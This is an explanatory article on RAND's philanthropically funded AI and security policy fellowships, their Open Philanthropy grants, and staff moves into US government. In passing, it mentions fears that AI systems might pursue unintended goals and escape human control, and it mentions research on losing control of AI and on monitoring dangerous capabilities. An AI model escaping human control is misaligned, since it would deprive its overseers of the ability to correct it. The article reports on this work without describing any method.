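# RAND's technology and security fellowships and the movement of its staff into the US government

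## What is RAND, and why did it start training people in AI policy?

RAND is a nonprofit research organisation headquartered in Santa Monica, California. It studies public policy, mostly for government clients in the United States. In 2023 it began using philanthropic gifts, mainly from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, to train and employ people working on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and national security. Some join through a fellowship that pays a stipend for research at RAND. The fellowship began at RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP), now part of the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology (RAND CAST). Some of the people RAND took on came from the community of researchers worried about severe risks from AI, and some later took posts in federal agencies, congressional offices and the bodies that test AI models for governments.

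### Government clients and private gifts

RAND traces its start to 1946, when the US Army Air Forces backed a research effort called Project RAND, short for "research and development". The project became an independent nonprofit in 1948. During the Cold War, its researchers worked on computing and the theory of nuclear deterrence. They later ran large domestic studies, including the Health Insurance Experiment, which measured how total health costs change when patients pay part of the bill. Most RAND research is public, but some is classified. By 2023 RAND had nearly 2,000 employees, according to *Matheny on RAND’s Legacy and Future*, a ChinaTalk interview with its president.

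Most of RAND's money comes from the federal government. RAND had about $556 million in income, including investment gains, in the year to September 2025, according to its *Consolidated Financial Statements*. Contracts and grants brought in $426 million of that, and federal agencies supplied 92% of the American share. Gifts to RAND as a whole rose to $97 million, from $33 million a year earlier.

RAND also runs four federally funded research and development centers, or FFRDCs. Defense Innovation Marketplace's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers and University Affiliated Research Centers* defines these as private nonprofit organisations that meet a special, long-term need for research or analysis which neither the government nor other private bodies could meet as effectively. An agency sponsors the centre, and a parent organisation such as RAND operates it. This arrangement brings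 the centre's staff close to their sponsor. DoD's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC)* lists the centre's duties, which include following rules on personal conflicts of interest and fully disclosing its affairs to the sponsoring agency.

Three of RAND's four centres serve the military. Project AIR FORCE descends directly from the 1946 project, the Arroyo Center works for the Army, and the National Defense Research Institute works for the defence secretary's office, the Joint Staff, the Navy and the Marine Corps, among others. The fourth, the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, does similar studies for the Department of Homeland Security on subjects from border management to disaster preparedness. All four produce only studies and analysis, and do not build weapons or run laboratories.

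In this kind of work, the client usually sets the question. RAND reserves its gifts and a modest endowment for problems that are, in its words, "too big, too complex, or too new for our clients to address". AI policy in 2023 fitted that description well. Neither TASP nor CAST is an FFRDC, and RAND says that CAST's researchers start much of their work themselves, with donors' support. The AI fellowship therefore grew out of RAND's philanthropic work, although officials know RAND mainly through its government contracts. Fellows arrive in Washington with the reputation RAND built over decades of client work, even when a donor pays their stipends.

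### The AI safety community and its funders

The AI safety community is a loose group of researchers, organisations and funders concerned with severe risks from advanced AI. Some fear that people will use AI to make biological weapons or mount cyberattacks. Others fear that AI systems will pursue goals their makers did not intend and escape human control. The community includes computer scientists who study how to make models behave as intended, and policy researchers who study what governments should require of AI companies. Its members disagree about how large the dangers are and how soon they might come.

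Many of them have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Around 2010, its early supporters gave much of their attention to charities that fight poverty and disease. Over time, much of the movement turned to catastrophic risks such as engineered pandemics and AI, arguing that even slightly reducing the chance of a disaster that could kill billions is worth a great deal.

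Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a leading funder in both circles. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and it makes grants for global health and animal welfare as well as AI safety. RAND lists it among the donors to Global and Emerging Risks, the research division that contains CAST, along with the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. This funding doesn't show what any particular researcher thinks, since a person can accept a stipend without sharing the donor's views.

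### From the White House to RAND

Jason Matheny became RAND's sixth president and chief executive on 5 July 2022, four weeks after RAND (2022) announced his appointment. He succeeded Michael Rich, who had led the organisation since 2011. Matheny came from the Biden White House, according to a biography from ARLIS, an intelligence research laboratory at the University of Maryland. He worked there on technology and national security as a deputy assistant to the president, deputy director for national security at the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and a coordinator at the National Security Council.

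Matheny was interested in technological catastrophe long before he joined RAND. In RAND's *The Future Could Be Brilliant* (2022), a profile from his first weeks in the job, he recalls working on an HIV prevention programme in India when news broke that scientists had synthesised the polio virus in a test tube. Colleagues had spent decades eradicating smallpox, and it now seemed only a matter of time before someone could rebuild that virus in a basement. He wrote to Andrew Marshall, who directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment and had raised early warnings about biotechnology, and Marshall introduced him to the national security world. Marshall had himself moved from a research job at RAND to the Pentagon, long before RAND had any AI fellowships.

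Matheny then joined the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. He first worked on ways to detect biological weapons, oversaw a large experiment in crowdsourced forecasting of world events, and became director in 2015. After that he founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University that studies AI among other technologies, and served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. He moved to the White House in 2021.

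His short list of priorities for RAND included "prevent technological disaster", the competitiveness of democracies and the decline of facts in public life. As an example of the technological risk, he told the profile's writer that anyone could synthesise a new virus for $100,000, while a vaccine cost more than $1 billion to develop, a ratio of 10,000 to 1 in the attacker's favour. Asked about his legacy, he said he hoped to have lowered the risk of human extinction by a minute fraction of a percent, "hopefully greater".

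His testimony to Congress the next spring comes closer to a reason for training people. In *RAND President and CEO Presenting to House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) identified AI and synthetic biology as two significant threats to national security. A week later, in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) explained to a Senate committee why AI was difficult for the government. He said that commercial companies, often outside the national security system, drive the technology, that it moves faster than agencies can change their policies or reorganise, and that most of the expertise needed to assess it is in the private sector.

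If the shortage is one of people, research reports alone will not fix it, because agencies still need staff who can read the reports and act on them. The fellowship's stated purpose fits this need. According to *Technology and Security Policy Fellows*, a listing on an effective altruism website, it "develops new generations of policy analysts and implementors" where technology and security meet. Analysts can stay at a think tank, but the people who implement federal policy mostly work in government, so training implementors means preparing people for jobs outside RAND. The link between Matheny's testimony and the fellowship is an inference, though a modest one.

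Jeff Alstott, the founding director of TASP, had, like Matheny, worked at IARPA, the National Security Council and the White House science office before RAND. He took a doctorate on complex networks at the University of Cambridge and then became a programme manager at IARPA, where he covered AI, biosecurity and forecasting. He told a Senate subcommittee in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) that he then held two White House posts. He was a director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, and an assistant director at the science office, where he covered technology competition and risks. The chair introduced him with the same two positions, according to the official hearing record, *Advanced Technology* (U.S. Senate, 2023).

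Matheny and Alstott moved from government to RAND, while the moves that have drawn most attention since then have been from RAND into government. Both men served in the White House before they joined RAND, so they should not be counted for that service among the people RAND sent into federal posts. Their experience may still help explain the later moves, because leaders who have worked in the White House know which offices lack technical staff and how those offices hire.

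The two sides sometimes overlapped. While he ran TASP, Alstott was also an expert at the National Science Foundation, the federal agency that funds basic research, where he managed a programme on forecasting technology and getting better returns from research spending, according to SCAI's *Jeff Alstott* (2025), a speaker's biography from the Singapore Conference on AI. Other RAND managers, like Alstott and Matheny, had worked in government. Jim Mitre, who led the Global and Emerging Risks division before he became chief research officer in January 2026, had spent more than a decade in senior roles at the Defense Department, according to RAND's (2026) announcement of his promotion. His successor at the division, Matan Chorev, had been principal deputy director of the Secretary of State's policy planning staff, according to RAND (2026).

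### From TASP to RAND CAST

TASP studied how powerful "dual-use" technologies, which have both civilian and harmful uses, affect competition between countries and the threats those countries face. It focused mainly on AI and biotechnology. Alstott connected the two in his 2023 testimony, arguing that AI models could already help people not working for any state plan biological attacks, while the machines that make genetic material were getting cheaper and spreading. He said oversight would have to cover each stage of an AI system's life, from the chips through the training to the release, because nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it in full.

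The Meselson Center, in the same division, worked on reducing risks from biological threats and emerging technologies. Its director, Sella Nevo, had previously led the Google team behind a flood forecasting service that issues warnings around the world, according to edX's *Sella Nevo*. At RAND he became known for work on protecting model weights, the numbers that encode what an AI model has learned and that a thief would need in order to copy the model. RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026) credits that work with setting a security standard that many leading AI companies now use, though this is RAND's assessment of its own work.

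The two centres' work overlapped a good deal because AI and biology are so closely linked. In one project described in the newsletter that announced their merger, researchers from RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, surveyed more than 1,100 publicly available AI tools for biology from 76 countries. They identified 57 at the frontier of capability and graded them by what they could do, how easily someone could misuse them, and how accessible and mature they were. Thirteen received a "red" rating, the highest priority for safeguards, and many of the riskiest were fully open source, so anyone could download them.

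The merger took effect on 1 October 2025, according to the same RAND newsletter. Both names appear in documents about the centre and its staff. For example, RAND sought technical AI policy researchers for TASP, whose work CAST now continues, in an undated job advert.

RAND's *Staff* page lists Nevo as the new centre's founding director. CAST kept the subjects of both predecessors. Its researchers work on the computing power and electricity that AI needs, the security of AI systems, biological risks and defences, and legal and policy options for governments. They also study "mirror life", a possible form of life made from mirror-image molecules that could endanger humans, animals and plants. In July 2026 Nevo described CAST's role as bringing together technologists, national security officials and policymakers.

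The main dates run as follows.

- 7 June 2022: RAND announces that Matheny will be its next president.
- 5 July 2022: Matheny takes office.
- 28 February and 8 March 2023: Matheny testifies to Congress on the threats from AI.
- 2023: RAND begins to use philanthropic gifts to train and employ people in AI and security policy.
- 19 September 2023: Alstott testifies to a Senate subcommittee.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI, with reporting rules that resemble some of Alstott's proposals.
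- 1 October 2025: TASP and the Meselson Center merge into RAND CAST.
- November 2025: Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving.
- 12 January 2026: Mitre becomes RAND's chief research officer.
- 12 March 2026: Chorev takes over the division that contains CAST. Matheny is still RAND's president.

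## How does the RAND fellowship work?

RAND fellows work at RAND for a limited time, and the programme does not place them in government. Those who want a federal job afterwards have to apply for one and persuade an agency or a congressional office to hire them.

Two listings on an effective altruism website describe the fellowship's terms. *Technology and Security Policy Fellows* covers the fellowship under TASP, and *Fellows, Center on AI, Security, and Technology* covers it after the merger. Both carry a notice that an AI wrote the summary, so the details may contain errors, but they agree on length, pay and eligibility. RAND's *Site Map* lists the fellowship under "Educational Opportunities", beside the graduate school and a fellowship for nuclear security researchers. RAND sends applicants for staff jobs to a separate portal.

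### Terms of the fellowship

RAND considers candidates at any stage from undergraduate study to mid-career. One fellow was finishing a bachelor's degree and working on a master's at Georgetown University during her fellowship, according to *Ashley Lin*, a short biography from the Foundation for American Innovation. She had already researched AI governance and Chinese technology for two policy organisations and a US military command.

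A fellowship usually lasts six months, and RAND can renew it up to a total of three years. An earlier version of the TASP listing gave a first term of one year and the same three-year maximum. Fellows can work full or part time, from home or from a RAND office in the United States or Britain, though the newer listing gives San Francisco and Washington as the preferred offices.

Fellows in the United States receive a stipend of $40,000 to $200,000 and support with health and dental insurance. Pay in Britain depends on experience. Neither listing gives a period for the dollar figures. They are probably annual, because a stipend of $200,000 for six months would equal $400,000 a year, far more than RAND has advertised for its fixed-term AI policy staff.

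Fellows spend most of their time on independent research into one of CAST's subjects, with a RAND expert as mentor. They may also work on projects for RAND's clients for up to one day a week on average. RAND's *Stanton Nuclear Security Fellows Program* has the same arrangement, with a year of independent research and up to one day a week on client projects. RAND seems to have used its usual fellowship format, not one designed to move AI specialists into government.

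Applicants must also be able to obtain and keep a security clearance, though they don't need to hold one already. In the United States, this requires citizenship. The British places are open to British citizens and to people who have lived in Britain for at least 12 months. Applicants also need the right to work in the country concerned.

### What a clearance and client work do for a later career

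A security clearance is a government decision that someone is eligible to see classified information up to a certain level: Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. People can't apply for one on their own. According to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *FAQS*, the employer has to decide that a job needs classified information and then start the process. Someone with a clearance may still see only the material that their job requires.

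Fellows must therefore be eligible for a security clearance, but the fellowship does not guarantee that they will leave with one. A fellow who works only from public sources may never need a clearance. Fellows are more likely to start the clearance process for client projects, since RAND is a federal contractor and some of its research is classified.

For those who do get a clearance, the main benefit is time. An agency that takes on someone with a current clearance generally cannot ask for a new security questionnaire, review the old investigation or begin fresh checks, according to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Reciprocity Examples*. Several exceptions could easily affect a former fellow:

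- The earlier clearance was only temporary.
- The new job needs Top Secret and the person holds Secret.
- The new job requires a polygraph test that the person has not taken.
- The last investigation is more than seven years old for Top Secret, or ten for Secret.

The age limits would rarely affect someone first cleared during a three-year fellowship. A gap between jobs could matter more, because a contractor's employee generally keeps a clearance only while continuously employed by that contractor and likely to need classified information, according to DCSA's *FAQs* for contractors' security officers. Transfers can also be delayed even when the rules favour the applicant. ClearanceJobs' *Understanding Security Clearance Reciprocity Between Federal Agencies* (2026) describes reciprocity as inconsistent and a major source of delay in federal hiring.

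A clearance also doesn't guarantee a job. RAND's *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* distinguishes clearance eligibility from agencies' separate assessment of whether a person's character and conduct suit the job. Still, recruiters value a clearance. In July 2026, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit separate from RAND, sought AI specialists for federal offices and preferred people with an active or past clearance. According to Ogar (2026), in *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*, this was because a prior clearance "significantly accelerates onboarding".

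Client work gives fellows experience that technical people often lack. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, used to recruit for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the think tank that Matheny founded. He recalled in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that many applicants knew the technology well but had no policy experience, which made them risky to hire. A RAND fellow can build a record of policy research and learn from client projects how an agency frames a question and who there will use the answer. This probably helps in a job interview, but client work takes up only one day a week, so the experience is limited.

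### Resident posts

RAND also hires "residents", who are employees on fixed-term contracts. In July 2025 RAND advertised for AI policy research residents at TASP. The appointments were for one year, could be renewed for up to three years in total, and could lead to a longer-term job. The salary range was $115,400 to $246,600, and the benefits included paid leave, insurance and a savings plan. RAND wanted the short first term "to create the urgency needed to drive ambitious change".

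Residents need more experience than the most junior fellows. The minimum was a doctorate, a master's degree with three years of relevant work, or a bachelor's degree with five. Their work is also closer to the day-to-day work of government. One of the hiring teams had responded to the White House's request for views on its AI Action Plan, and residents were expected to develop policy options at short notice as opportunities arose. RAND preferred candidates who had already worked in or with government, ideally with experience of how agencies agree on policy with each other.

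The same advert listed the National Security Council, the Defense Department and Congress among the places where TASP alumni had gone on to "important roles", without giving names or numbers. RAND presents government as one natural next step, along with AI companies and other think tanks, but an advert is weak evidence of how many fellows go into government.

The clearance rules are looser for resident posts than for the fellowship. RAND prefers residents who can obtain a security clearance but does not require it. A non-citizen with a green card could therefore apply for a resident post but could not be an American fellow. RAND does not sponsor visas for term employees, so applying is harder for anyone who needs one.

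The terms have since changed. RAND's *AI Policy Resident* (2026), an advert from April, gave a range of $110,900 to $183,300. The same range appears in RAND's *AI Policy Research Resident, Associate / Specialist*, which offers three years from the start and is for full-time candidates. The top of the range fell partly because RAND left out the "expert" grade, which had accounted for the $246,600. The maximum also fell for associates, from $167,300 to $152,500, and for specialists, from $209,000 to $183,300. That advert puts CAST's size at more than 75 people.

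### How the Horizon fellowship differs

The RAND fellowship is separate from the one Horizon runs, but the two are easy to confuse. Both prepare people for careers in AI policy, and Open Philanthropy has funded both organisations. RAND also hosts some Horizon fellows, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported. They work at RAND and may reasonably be called fellows there, but Horizon selected them and pays their salaries.

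Horizon's programme has aimed to place fellows from the beginning. In 2021 Open Philanthropy invited applications for a fellowship that would train people and help them find full-time posts in executive agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. It incubated the project and provided almost $3 million for the 2022 class. Zwetsloot then set Horizon up as an independent nonprofit, which by late 2023 had other donors, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund. More than 80 fellows had been placed by early 2026, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's job advert *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*.

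The process takes most of a year. Applicants for the 2027 class had until 30 August 2026 to apply, and then went through interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Those Horizon selects train part time from January to March 2027, mostly online, in subjects such as memo writing and how the federal government works. In April and May they approach possible hosts, with introductions and interview practice from Horizon. Hosts make their own choices, so selection by Horizon does not guarantee a place in an agency, though Horizon puts its matching rate at nearly 100%.

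Most placements then start in the summer. Junior fellows get six months and can go only to think tanks. Fellows and senior fellows get 12 months, with a possible second term. Base pay is $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows, plus $17,000 towards benefits. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000. Zwetsloot said at the time that Horizon did not want to pay so much that it attracted people who would later refuse a government salary.

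Citizenship matters less at Horizon than at RAND. *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?*, Horizon's call for applications to its 2025 class, was open to green card holders and foreign students with temporary permission to work. Clearance requirements are most common in the executive branch, and permanent residents can work in most congressional offices and think tanks. However, Horizon's rapid response programme, which places experienced people only in executive branch offices, requires citizenship.

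The host organisation supervises and directs a Horizon fellow's work. Critics have objected to donor-funded staff in congressional offices. Zwetsloot says Horizon takes no policy positions and turns away donors who want to influence specific policies.

| | RAND fellowship | Horizon fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects | RAND | Horizon chooses the class, then a host chooses the fellow |
| Who pays | RAND, with philanthropic gifts | Horizon, with philanthropic gifts |
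| Where the fellow works | At RAND or remotely for RAND | At a federal agency, a congressional office or a think tank, sometimes RAND |
| Who directs the work | The fellow, with a RAND mentor and within CAST's subjects | The host organisation |

Horizon says over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time roles in policy and government. The figure combines think tank jobs with federal ones, so it does not show how many stayed in government.

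### From application to a government job: an illustration

Suppose an American software engineer has spent four years in cloud security and wants to work on AI policy. She applies to RAND's fellowship, and RAND takes her on full time for six months at $120,000 a year. She studies how AI companies could stop thieves from copying their models. RAND then renews the fellowship for another year.

During that year she spends one day a week on a study for a Defense Department client. The study uses Secret material, so RAND starts the clearance process and the government finds her eligible. By the end of the year she has published two reports, done about 50 days of client work and got to know a few officials.

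She then sees a vacancy at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports of advanced chips. She applies as an outsider because RAND has no place reserved for her, and the bureau may well prefer someone else. If it picks her, it still checks her suitability for federal employment. It should accept her Secret clearance if she has no gap between jobs, but a job that needs Top Secret would require more vetting. Once she starts, her fellowship ends and the government pays her salary.

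The same engineer might have spent her first year at the Commerce Department through Horizon, which has placed fellows there before. She would have reported to officials there while Horizon paid her $130,000. When the placement ended, she too would have had to find a job.

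## Who paid for the fellowships, and on what terms?

Open Philanthropy is the main known donor to the RAND fellowship. Between April 2023 and May 2025 it made six gifts to RAND, totalling $32 million, under its programme on risks from advanced AI. Part of that money paid for fellowships, but the published grant records do not show how much.

Open Philanthropy recommends grants, and most of the money for them comes from Good Ventures. Cari Tuna is the president of Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz is its secretary and treasurer, and neither takes a salary, according to ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*. The foundation had $7.9 billion in assets in June 2024.

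### The six gifts

The table draws on Open Philanthropy's and Good Ventures' grant records, each titled *RAND Corporation*. "Training" is short for "technology policy training program", the term used in the records.

| Award date | Amount | Stated purpose | Uses Matheny chose | Recommending officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Fellowships and research on emerging technology | Training; a research fund | Luke Muehlhauser |
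| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Multiple initiatives | Training; RAND's graduate school; a China research centre; a research fund | Luke Muehlhauser |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Two initiatives around emerging technology | Training; a research fund | Luke Muehlhauser |
| July 2024 | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| August 2024 | $6 million | The work of RAND | TASP | Trevor Levin |
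| May 2025 | $2.5 million | Multiple programmes related to emerging technologies | The same four as in October 2023 | Luke Muehlhauser |

Muehlhauser led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, and Levin worked on its AI governance and policy team. The July 2024 date is an inference. Open Philanthropy lists a $5 million gift from 2024 without a month, and its record of the August gift mentions "July 2024 support". The other two gifts from that year are dated, so the $5 million gift is almost certainly the July one.

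The RAND fellowship does not appear by name in the records. However, the April 2023 entry lists the money's purpose as fellowships and research, then describes the same money as launching a training programme and a research fund. The training programme is therefore very probably the fellowship that began at TASP.

The latest gift with a confirmed amount dates from May 2025. RAND's *How We're Funded*, which covers the year to September 2025 and names donors of at least $100,000, lists an unrestricted gift from the National Philanthropic Trust "as recommended by Coefficient Giving", the same funder's new name. The Trust is a charity that manages giving accounts for donors. This could be the May 2025 gift, since the dates fit, but RAND does not publish the amount.

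Open Philanthropy recommended a separate gift of $14 million to RAND, again for Matheny to spend as he saw fit, and he put it towards biosecurity. The uses included research on pandemic preparedness and work to build a "talent pipeline" for the field. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who led Open Philanthropy's biosecurity work, made the recommendation. The $32 million total excludes this gift because it came from a different programme, although CAST also studies biological risks.

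### What a gift at the president's discretion means

Open Philanthropy gave RAND the money to spend at Matheny's discretion, and he decided which programmes would receive it. Most RAND clients, by contrast, pay for a particular study, and a foundation can restrict a grant to a named project.

Matheny's use of the money suggests that he had real discretion over it. Open Philanthropy filed the October 2023 gift under risks from advanced AI, but according to Good Ventures, he put some of it into RAND's graduate school and a new centre for China studies. Neither is an AI safety project, though both might do useful work on AI. Good Ventures records that the May 2025 gift went to the same four uses, so the funder gave again after seeing how widely he had spread the earlier money.

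Good Ventures described its payments to RAND in similarly broad terms in its tax filing. Its *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation* for the year to June 2023 gives "general support" as the purpose of every payment to RAND. The foundation was often much more specific about other payments. The same filing lists $312,959 to the University of Maryland for a fellowship in technology and national security, and it names some technology policy fellows, with awards such as $114,050 each. The RAND entries name no fellows because the foundation paid RAND, and RAND chose whom to support.

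The published terms give Open Philanthropy no right to select fellows, set their research questions, approve their reports or steer them towards government jobs, and they don't commit RAND to a particular number of fellows. Good Ventures, the foundation, also declared on its tax form that it had not tried to influence legislation that year, but this is its own account and covers only one of the years in question.

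Open Philanthropy could still expect RAND to build expertise in a field it cared about, under a president whose judgement it trusted. Because it made six separate gifts in just over two years, it had several chances to reconsider, and a programme that depends on renewals has a reason to keep its donor satisfied even when the donor asks for nothing. The records do not show what the two sides discussed beforehand. Matheny may have settled on a training programme before the first gift arrived, with the funder's knowledge, in which case his discretion mattered less in practice than the written terms suggest.

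Open Philanthropy's stated reasons for giving concerned Matheny and RAND, not any policy it wanted. Its record of the first gift said it had been impressed with Matheny's work at IARPA, at the Georgetown think tank he founded and in the White House. It also thought RAND was well placed to use the money to great effect. The research fund was meant to produce information that policymakers need to make wise decisions about technology and security. Open Philanthropy repeated these reasons almost word for word a year later.

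Open Philanthropy said only that Matheny had allocated the $6 million gift of August 2024 to TASP, and that the gift fell within its work on risks from advanced AI. This was the only one of the six gifts for which the records name the centre itself. It gave TASP more flexibility than a gift for training alone, because the centre could have spent it on fellows, permanent researchers, computing or events.

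### Why the records do not give the cost of the fellowships

The grant records list the uses of each gift but not how much went to each use. The $5.5 million from April 2023 covered both training and a research fund, and either could have taken most of it. The lists for October 2023 and May 2025 may also be incomplete, since both introduce the four uses with the word "including". A research fund could also have paid for work by fellows, in which case even people inside RAND would find it hard to separate the two uses.

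If Matheny split each gift equally among its named uses, training would have received half of the $8 million given in April 2023 and April 2024 ($4 million) and a quarter of the $13 million given in October 2023 and May 2025 ($3.25 million). That comes to $7.25 million, not counting anything from the gifts of July and August 2024. At $120,000 a year, the middle of the advertised stipend range, this would pay roughly 60 fellows for one year each.

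The $32 million would have paid for about 267 stipends if all of it had gone on them. That number is certainly too high, because some of the money went to the graduate school and the China centre, and RAND also has to pay for insurance, mentors and offices. The figure of 60 is based on an equal split that nobody has confirmed, and neither number is an estimate of how many people RAND trained.

Tax records do not settle the matter either. In the year to June 2023, Good Ventures reported four payments to RAND:

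- $5.5 million
- $10 million
- $666,667
- $10.5 million

Together they come to $26.7 million, or about 8% of the $320.9 million in grants the foundation paid that year. It had also approved $23.8 million to be paid to RAND in later years. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, a profile compiled from tax filings, shows five more payments in 2024 and a two-year total of $39.3 million.

These payments only partly match the six gifts. The $5.5 million is presumably the first gift. The $10.5 million equals the second, but Good Ventures reported paying it by the end of June 2023, more than three months before the award date in the grant records. Either the foundation recorded the award after paying it, or these were two different gifts of the same size. The first seems more likely, and it would mean that the dates in the table do not always show when RAND received the money.

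The $10 million payment matches none of the six. It may have been for biosecurity or some other project, but "general support" doesn't specify the purpose. The gifts in the table dated up to June 2024 add up to $18.5 million, less than half of what Good Ventures paid RAND over roughly the same period, so the foundation's total giving to RAND can't all be counted as money for AI fellowships.

RAND put donors' money into programmes, so a person's fellowship does not show which donor paid for it. A 2024 fellow's stipend may have come from Open Philanthropy, another donor, or a mixture of donors.

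### How large the gifts were beside RAND's income

RAND reports revenue of $469.7 million for fiscal 2025. It lists contributions and foundation money as separate categories, which gives these shares:

- Contributions: $59.2 million ÷ $469.7 million = 12.6%.
- Foundations: $32.2 million ÷ $469.7 million = 6.9%.
- Both together: $91.4 million ÷ $469.7 million = 19.5%.
- US federal agencies: $334.2 million ÷ $469.7 million = 71.2%.

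These figures leave out subcontracts and RAND-initiated research. That may be why they are lower than those in RAND's audited accounts for the same year, which show $97 million in gifts. By either count, most philanthropic money at RAND is unrelated to AI. The funders include foundations concerned with schools, health care, housing and veterans.

Open Philanthropy's share of RAND's revenue was smaller still, and RAND as a whole could have operated without it. Going by award dates, $5.5 million of its AI gifts fell in RAND's fiscal 2023, $24 million in fiscal 2024 and $2.5 million in fiscal 2025. The fiscal 2024 gifts equal 5.1% of RAND's fiscal 2025 revenue, the three-year average of $10.7 million equals 2.3%, and the single fiscal 2025 gift equals 0.5%.

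The centre that runs the fellowship probably could not have done so easily. CAST has roughly 75 people, and paying each of them the middle of the 2026 salary range for residents would cost about $11 million a year, close to the average of Open Philanthropy's AI gifts. The comparison is crude, since the centre has other donors and costs, and not everyone there earns a resident's salary. Still, Open Philanthropy may supply a large part of the centre's budget, even though it supplies around a fiftieth of RAND's income.

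### Other donors

Several other donors on RAND's list for fiscal 2025 belong to the same philanthropic circles. Jaan Tallinn made a directed gift, meaning one for a particular purpose, as did Effektiv Spenden, a German organisation that channels donations to charities it considers highly effective. The unrestricted donors include the Stone Effective Giving Fund and Longview, which is probably Longview Philanthropy, an adviser that helps donors fund work on AI and other global risks. RAND publishes neither the amounts nor the projects, so the list alone does not show whether any of these gifts paid for the fellowship.

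Grantable's profile also lists $1 million in 2024 from Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs commit part of their wealth to good causes. The filing gives the grant's purpose as "charitable activities", which is no more informative than "general support".

The Audacious Project, which brings donors together behind ambitious proposals, raised a larger sum, about $38 million, for work outside the fellowship. The money was for Canary, a joint project of RAND and the AI testing nonprofit METR to develop tests that monitor AI systems for dangerous capabilities, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). About $17 million was for METR's work, which leaves about $21 million for the rest of the project, presumably most of it at RAND. The High Tide Foundation gave RAND $333,334 for Canary in 2024, according to Grantable.

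AI companies are almost absent from the list. OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear, although either could have given less than the $100,000 threshold for being listed. Microsoft's Dutch business is among the private clients, but RAND's income from the private sector totaled only $2.9 million, or 0.6% of revenue.

RAND says that its research is free of commercial, partisan and ideological bias, whoever sponsors it. This is easier to believe of RAND as a whole, which has more than 380 clients, grantmakers and donors, than of a centre that depends heavily on a few of them. The assurance also covers only the research. Donors can affect which subjects an organisation studies and whom it trains without changing its findings, and Open Philanthropy's first gift launched both a training programme and a research fund. Critics who say that donors bought influence through RAND object to those choices as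 well as to what its researchers wrote.

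## Whom did RAND hire from the AI safety community?

RAND hired several researchers from organisations in or close to the AI safety community, most of which study how governments should handle advanced AI. It also hired a diplomat, an intelligence analyst, a cybersecurity specialist and computer scientists with no obvious tie to that community. Public biographies list where about a dozen of these people worked before RAND, but not what any of them believed about AI.

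### Where candidates heard about RAND

The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, which listed the fellowship, has also listed ordinary jobs at CAST. In June 2026 it advertised for AI policy research residents under the heading "Direct high impact on an important cause". Another 2026 listing was for an operations job that included "high-velocity hiring" for AI security and biosecurity research, so CAST was apparently still recruiting quickly.

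80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit that grew out of effective altruism, has a page that lists RAND's job openings and describes the fellowship. The page also links to a podcast interview with Sihao Huang, a RAND fellow, about the risk that competition over AI leads the United States and China into war. Someone looking for a career in reducing AI risk could find RAND this way without having considered working at a defence think tank.

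These listings are weak evidence that RAND sought out effective altruists, because both sites gather openings from many employers and RAND may not have asked to be listed. In 2025 RAND also advertised for technical AI policy researchers on ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with security clearances.

Training programmes offer another route. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a think tank, runs three-month research fellowships. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* lists RAND among the think tanks where its alumni, affiliates and staff have worked, though some of them may have worked at RAND before coming to GovAI.

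The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, runs a similar three-month programme. Its *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* explicitly lists RAND among the places where alumni have taken full-time jobs. IAPS expected to take up to 45 fellows, on stipends of $18,000 or $24,000. Neither organisation publishes how many went to RAND.

Some RAND staff also teach on these programmes. Mauricio Baker, who researches AI policy at RAND and the University of Oxford and earlier did contract work for OpenAI, was a mentor for IAPS's 2026 fellows. He supervises projects on verification, meaning ways to check that countries or companies are keeping to an agreement about AI. A fellow could work with him for three months and then apply to RAND with a reference from someone already there. Such contacts may matter more than job boards in a field this small, though no public record shows how individual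 people were hired.

### What RAND asked for

RAND's July 2025 advert, *AI Policy Research Resident*, required candidates to be familiar with potential advances in AI and their implications for national security, or able to learn quickly. Candidates could show their interest in the centre's subjects through degrees, jobs, publications or personal blog posts. Accepting blog posts probably helped people from the AI safety community, who do much of their arguing on blogs and forums. Possible subjects included administrative law, China's AI industry and contingency plans for losing control of an AI system.

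Applicants for the technical posts from the same summer needed expertise in subjects such as export controls, AI chips and data centres, or the ability to develop it quickly. They also had to understand "the importance of powerful AI systems". RAND preferred people who had worked in or with government or at a leading AI company, and it welcomed those who could read Chinese sources. Applicants could send a sample of their code.

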